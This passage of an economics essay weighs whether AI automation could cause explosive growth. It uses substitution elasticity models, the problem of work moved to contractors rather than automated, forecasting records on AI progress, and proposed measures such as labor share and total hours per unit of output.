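| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

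Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes unlimited cognitive work worth less than a fifth of GDP. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and mention estimates both below and above 1. The value of σ is one of the main things the forecasts depend on. If it were 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would make total output infinite, which is a good reason to think it is lower. But the table shows how much the results differ even among values below 1.

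If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, unlimited automation of 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by about 3.6. If the last 5 percent always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

They also simulate the whole feedback loop at two speeds. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so this result only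 means that the model has no upper limit on growth.

The historical data behind the simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated over the past 70 years, and they call this measurement "heroic". By their count, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

Critics mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040, which is higher than in the March version of the paper, so the estimates are still changing.

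Research has weak links too. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI increases the resources going into research by about a third by 2030, but the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. The gain is small because new ideas get harder to find, extra research takes decades to have its full effect, and much of it still depends on physical work. But the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and can't produce takeoff. Korinek and colleagues say the 0.6 percent estimate is probably too low.

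### Moved work and the speed of the loop

Suppose a company's staff do all 100 hours of human work that a product takes. The company cuts their time to 20 hours, but contractors and customers now spend 50 hours on the product. Output per employee hour rises fivefold, which looks like 80 percent automation. But people still spend 70 hours in total, so human work has fallen by only 30 percent.

If nobody can automate those 70 hours, output per total hour can never exceed 1.43 times its old level. Presto's investors faced the same problem when the company reported that 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, while people abroad were typing in the orders. Moved work isn't evidence that AI has removed a weak link, but it doesn't prove that takeoff is impossible either, because a company may move work to cheap labor now and automate it in five years.

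Jones and Tonetti's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It has a measure of how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself:

strength ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × x) ÷ 3%

In this formula, x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks, 0.5 percent is people's improvement, and 3 percent is the economy's starting growth rate. If the strength stays above 1 and no task needs people forever, growth explodes. x starts at 1.7 percent in the slow simulation, which gives a strength of about 1, and at 4 percent in the fast one, which gives about 2.

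Anyone who estimated x from company reports could mistake moved work for automation. If x seemed to be 4 percent but a third of that was moved work, the true rate would be 2.7 percent and the strength 1.4. Growth would still explode, but later. At that apparent rate, more than half of the measured automation would have to be moved work to bring the strength below 1 and rule out takeoff.

### What firm studies miss

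People who expect takeoff can fairly object that most of the firm studies tested old AI. The support agents used GPT-3, and the early experiments on programmers date from 2022 and 2023. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios with gains of 35 to 57 percent per task, based on field trials and leading firms. They also cite an estimate, based on people's conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which implies that people finish tasks about five times as fast with AI. That estimate is probably too high for an average task, since people use AI where it helps most and may have to check its work later. But the gain from current models could easily be well above the trials' figures.

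Official statistics also miss some real gains, such as the value people get from free chatbots, and can understate productivity while companies reorganize. Correcting only for shifted work would make AI look less useful than it is.

A more basic objection is that takeoff depends on what AI can do, especially in research, and call centers are a poor guide to that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI's abilities with 18 months of progress and found that most were too low. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

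| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

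Mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Research in mathematics has few physical steps that can slow it down. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it. In drug development, AI may quickly suggest many promising molecules, but researchers still have to test them on patients. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can do difficult research, but weaker evidence that research as a whole will speed up as much. Similarly, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of software releases.

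Todd also reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any, even though AI's abilities have improved faster than expected.

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing very rapidly but still consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Annual growth of 4.7 percent would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich. They think the higher rate requires automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and through research, while people keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap. Companies would also need enough buyers to justify the investment, and AI-driven cyberattacks could not destroy much of the value.

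The condition about spending is the least obvious. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people will spend more of their money on things like nursing care or a house by the sea, because they won't want a thousand times more legal advice. Growth will then depend on how fast the economy can supply those other things.

But weak links also make today's ordinary growth poor evidence against takeoff. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the path that ends in explosive growth looks the same for 75 years as the path where growth fades. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the differences appear after 2027.

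Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. It suggests that they may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views of AI. If so, few people in either group will change their minds because of another benchmark result or another disappointing quarter of productivity growth.

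### Evidence that would separate the views

GDP growth will eventually distinguish the scenarios. In the extreme one, it reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, and in the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point. Moll and Imas have publicly bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet clearly tests the most dramatic forecasts, but its outcome would be the same whether growth was 3 percent or 12 percent.

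Labor's share of national income could give an earlier signal. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, it falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Domestic outsourcing has little direct effect on this share, because a contractor's wages count as much as an employee's. A fall could have other causes, such as higher profits. It could also reverse later. In Jones and Tonetti's model, almost all income eventually goes to labor if some tasks always need people.

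For research, the useful measure is the hours of human work needed to get from an idea to a product in use, including those of laboratory technicians and people who run trials. Calendar time also matters, because if AI cuts the analysis from a month to a day but the trial still takes three years, the research loop has hardly sped up.

The most direct evidence would be output that keeps growing while total human hours per unit fall across a whole supply chain. Suppose an insurer needs the following hours for every 1,000 claims:

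| Who does the work | Before AI | Mostly moved | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's staff | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| Contractors, at home and abroad | 200 | 380 | 80 |
| Staff at other suppliers | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Customers | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 420 |

In both cases, the insurer can report that output per employee hour rose 167 percent. Output per total hour rises 3 percent if most of the work has moved and 138 percent if AI has automated it.

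Even the result in the last column would be only a large one-time gain. For takeoff, total hours would have to keep falling in most industries, including construction and care, and in the factories and power plants that supply the AI. The count should also include the hours of the people who build and maintain the AI, divided across all the claims it handles. If the insurer's total stays at around 420 hours for years while its AI keeps getting better, the remaining work is a weak link that limits further gains.
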